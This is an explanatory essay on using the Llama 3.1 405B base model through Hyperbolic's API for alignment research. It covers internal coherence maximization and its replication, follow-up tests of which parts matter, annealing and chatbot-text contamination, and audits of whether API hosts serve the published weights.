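Unlike writers, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted base models to help them tell whether an instruct model's behavior, such as refusing a request or spotting a false claim, came from pretraining or from later training. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B went through the same pretraining, so a real difference between them comes from the later training, and an ability they share was probably there before it. But a base model can fail a task just because the prompt didn't make the task clear, so an apparent difference in ability may not be real.

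### Internal coherence maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked how much of an assistant's judgment a base model already has. Companies usually train assistants on human demonstrations and ratings, which become unreliable when a task is too hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues instead trained base models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that a base model can best predict from one another.

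ICM turns every task into true-or-false items. An item might give a question and a proposed answer, then break off just before the word "True" or "False", which is the label. To test one label, the software puts all the other items and their labels into the prompt as examples and looks up the log-probability that the model gives to this one. The sum over all items is the mutual predictability of the set D:

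P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its label. Labels that follow a rule the model knows score well, because the other examples reveal the rule. Unfortunately, so do labels that are all "True". The full score therefore subtracts a count of logical contradictions, I(D), such as two different answers to one math problem that are both "True":

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

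The weight α starts at 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, roughly as follows:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on the tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity every label in a set has the same one:

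| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top row follows the ordinary idea of harm, and the second consistently reverses it. In the third, lying is wrong but cheating is acceptable, so each pair is a poor guide to the other. The all-true set still scores highest, because its two contradictory pairs lower its score by only 4 points, even though the formula counts each pair twice. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a separate step to repair them.

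With 1,000 items there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM has to search by trial and error. It starts by randomly labeling a few items, typically eight. At each step it picks a new item or returns to an old one, and gives it the label with the higher probability under the model, given the other labels. If the new label contradicts another item's label, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two items and keeps the one with the best score.

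If the new set scores higher than the old one, ICM keeps it. If the score drops by d, ICM still keeps the new set with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, ICM has a 61% chance of accepting a 5-point drop at the first step and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some drops lets the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

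Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the labels, using the 8B model for math and the 70B model for the other benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy in percent, next to that of models fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels and on labels from GPT-4o:

| Task | ICM's labels | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
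| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Alpaca's labels are the preferences of individual annotators. On the blog posts, people scored only about 60%. These results suggest that the base models could already make such judgments, and that training on their own labels mainly brought out that ability. A control experiment supports this, because performance dropped when the researchers replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random.

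ICM can only find a concept that the model would apply without being told to. The researchers built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of their own work, adds that the method fails on long inputs because too few examples fit into the prompt.

### A replication through Hyperbolic's API

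None of those experiments used the 405B model. The GitHub user mychiffonn wrote a smaller version, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, that runs through Hyperbolic's API. The project lists Llama 3.1 405B as its instruct model but doesn't name its base model. The base model was most likely the 405B base, because that is the only one on Hyperbolic's price list.

The replication used 100 examples from TruthfulQA and left out the step that repairs contradictions. It gave the base model the ICM labels as examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 60% over four runs, compared with about 65% for the base model with no examples.

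With 100 examples, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test can't show that ICM made the base model worse. Repeating the run four times helps less than it seems to if the questions stay the same. But the sample is big enough to show that this version of ICM fell far short of the 91% in the original work, because a score of 60 out of 100 would be practically impossible if its true accuracy were 91%. The missing repair step, the lack of fine-tuning, the different model or an error in the code could each explain the gap, and the test can't separate them.

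The instruct model at first got 50%, but 25% to 30% of its replies were empty, probably because of a fault in the connection or the serving software. Accuracy rose once mychiffonn had the program retry them. If the program counted the empty replies as wrong, the instruct model had been right on 67% to 71% of the questions it answered, slightly better than the base model. A researcher who hadn't looked at the raw replies could have blamed the low score on Meta's instruction training.

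Other alignment research that names this endpoint is hard to find, but more studies may have used it, since authors often name a model without naming the host.

### How much of ICM is necessary

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tested which parts of ICM mattered. They compared a base model's score with no examples to its score with many correctly labeled ones, and measured how much of that gap each method closed. On GSM8K, for example, the model scored about 51% with no examples, 61% with four randomly labeled ones and 68% with correctly labeled ones, so the random labels closed 10/17, or 59%, of the gap.

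Across the datasets, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Such examples show the model the task and the form of the answer, but not which answers are right. A simple method closed 83% to 100% of the gap by feeding the model's predictions back in as examples and making them logically consistent after each round. A good result from ICM on these datasets therefore doesn't show that its elaborate search was necessary.

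The follow-up also raises doubts about TruthfulQA. In the original experiments, the consistency rule for that dataset forced answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels matched. This leaks information, because a model that recognizes one obviously false answer can then label the other false answers correctly. The replication through Hyperbolic left the rule out, which may explain part of its low score but probably not most of it, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without the rule.

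Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM even with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the model must rescore all the existing labels each time a new one is added. Through an API, the cost grows faster than the number of requests, because each prompt also gets longer. For 100 items of 50 tokens each, rescoring the whole set after every addition would take about 5,000 requests and 17 million tokens, or $68 at Hyperbolic's price of $4 per million. Twice as many items would cost about eight times as much.

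The simpler methods also have limits. When the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points with correct labels but mostly did not improve with the model's own labels. They see no strong reason to expect such methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, particularly where a mistaken human belief is as prominent in the model as the truth.

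### Annealing and chatbot text

All this research treats the base model as a record of what pretraining produced. Hyperbolic advertised the 405B base as "the purest form of the model", but *Getting Started with Base Models* is less favorable and lists the Llama models as "known annealed models".

Annealing is the last stage of pretraining, in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls to zero so that the model can settle. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta also gave more weight to high-quality sources during this stage and averaged several copies of the model saved during it. The complaint is that a model trained last on selected text predicts text in general less accurately. It may favor tidy, correct prose over the range of things people write.

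According to Meta's paper, the annealing stage covered the final 40 million tokens. That may be a misprint for 40 billion, the amount Meta used in annealing experiments on the 8B model, because each update by then covered 16 million tokens, so 40 million would allow fewer than three updates. Even 40 billion would be only about a quarter of one percent of the 15.6 trillion training tokens. When Meta added the training problems from two math benchmarks to the annealing data, the 8B model's scores rose markedly, but the 405B model's hardly changed. Annealing may therefore have altered the largest model's abilities less than those of the small ones, though the result is little evidence of how it affected the model's style. Meta also filtered and weighted its data throughout pretraining, so the model would not have mirrored the web even without annealing.

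Chatbot text in the pretraining data is a bigger problem for some questions. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Llama 3.1's data runs to the end of 2023. By then, people had posted many chatbot conversations online. A base model trained on them can learn how assistants talk before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. If it continues a dialogue with a polite refusal from the assistant, a researcher can't conclude that refusals arise naturally from human writing, because the model may be imitating ChatGPT.

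*Getting Started with Base Models* proposes two checks for annealing, one of which is to ask the model for random numbers and see whether the answers cluster. The Llama base models that West and Potts tested mildly favored 7, but this isn't evidence of annealing, because people also favor 7 and a good predictor of human text should do the same.

The other check is to write a conversation between a user and an assistant as plain text, stop where the assistant's reply begins, and inspect the probabilities of the next token. If a few stock openings such as "Sure" have nearly all the probability, the model has learned to write like an assistant. But there is no agreed threshold, and a high probability could come from chatbot text in the main run as easily as from annealing. A model from before 2022 would be a useful comparison.

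The 405B base was still informative for comparisons with the instruct version. Annealing and exposure to chatbot text both happened before Meta split the two versions, so neither can explain a difference between them. The base model's varied continuations in Karpathy's demonstration and its score in the Prague linguists' benchmark also suggest that it had kept most of its range. It provides weaker evidence for claims about what a model learns from human writing alone, which require a model trained on data with no chatbot text.

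### What the API hid

API customers cannot read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text, as someone running the model could. That rules out probes, small classifiers trained on activations to detect, for example, whether a model represents a statement as true. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with one such method, and Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability. Neither experiment could have been run on Hyperbolic's endpoint. Hyperbolic's customers also could not fine-tune the base model there, and Wen and colleagues got their main results by fine-tuning.

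ICM's score needs log-probabilities, which an API provides only if the host returns them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports getting them from 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered, or 23%. The study tracked eight Hyperbolic endpoints with a method that depends on log-probabilities, so those eight must have returned them, but the 405B base may not have been among the eight. Without log-probabilities, a researcher has to sample the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each token appears. A hundred samples can estimate a probability near 65% to within about 5 points, but are far too few to estimate a probability of one in a thousand.

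A customer also has to trust that the host is running the model it names. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 papers that had used unofficial resellers of closed models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical benchmark through three of these resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Hyperbolic was not that kind of reseller, but hosts that operate openly can also serve models that differ from the published weights.

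In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints for Llama models at nine companies, not including Hyperbolic, for *Model Equality Testing* (2024). For each prompt, they took several outputs from the endpoint and several from Meta's weights, and checked whether outputs from different sources differed more than outputs from the same source. Eleven endpoints failed this test. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found in August 2026 that all six outside routes to a model differed from the official one on its 12 test prompts.

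A difference in outputs may mean that a host has rounded the weights to fewer bits, but it doesn't prove it. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which the serving software alone changed the outputs of identical weights.

One audit did include Hyperbolic, though for a much smaller model. In *DiFR* (November 2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at a temperature of zero. They ran the outputs through their own BF16 copy of the model and measured how far each token scored below the copy's top-scoring token. Groq's outputs were close to BF16 and Silicon Flow's to FP8. Outputs from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more than either.

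The researchers traced much of the divergence at Cerebras and DeepInfra to an older chat template, but didn't explain Hyperbolic's. They caution that a high score indicates a different setup and doesn't measure quality. The result is only weak evidence about the 405B base, since a completion request uses no chat template and avoids one common cause of divergence. Still, a researcher shouldn't assume that the endpoint matched Meta's weights exactly.

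Hyperbolic did better on stability, though the evidence is limited. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. They detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at Hyperbolic. They observed Hyperbolic's eight endpoints for a combined 1.8 years. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a host would have about a one-in-five chance of showing none in that time. Even a stable endpoint can differ from the published weights.

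To check the 405B base itself, a researcher would have needed outputs from a trusted copy. They could have produced these by renting sixteen GPUs for an hour or two, for about $50 to $100. The choice of test would also have mattered. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), three tests that compare samples of text, including the one from Gao and colleagues, mostly missed the rounding of small models to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues, however, could detect it within a few thousand tokens.

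Hyperbolic has closed the endpoint, so nobody can repeat an experiment on it exactly. But anyone who saved their prompts and outputs at a temperature of zero can still run them through Meta's weights to check how closely the model they studied matched the one Meta released.
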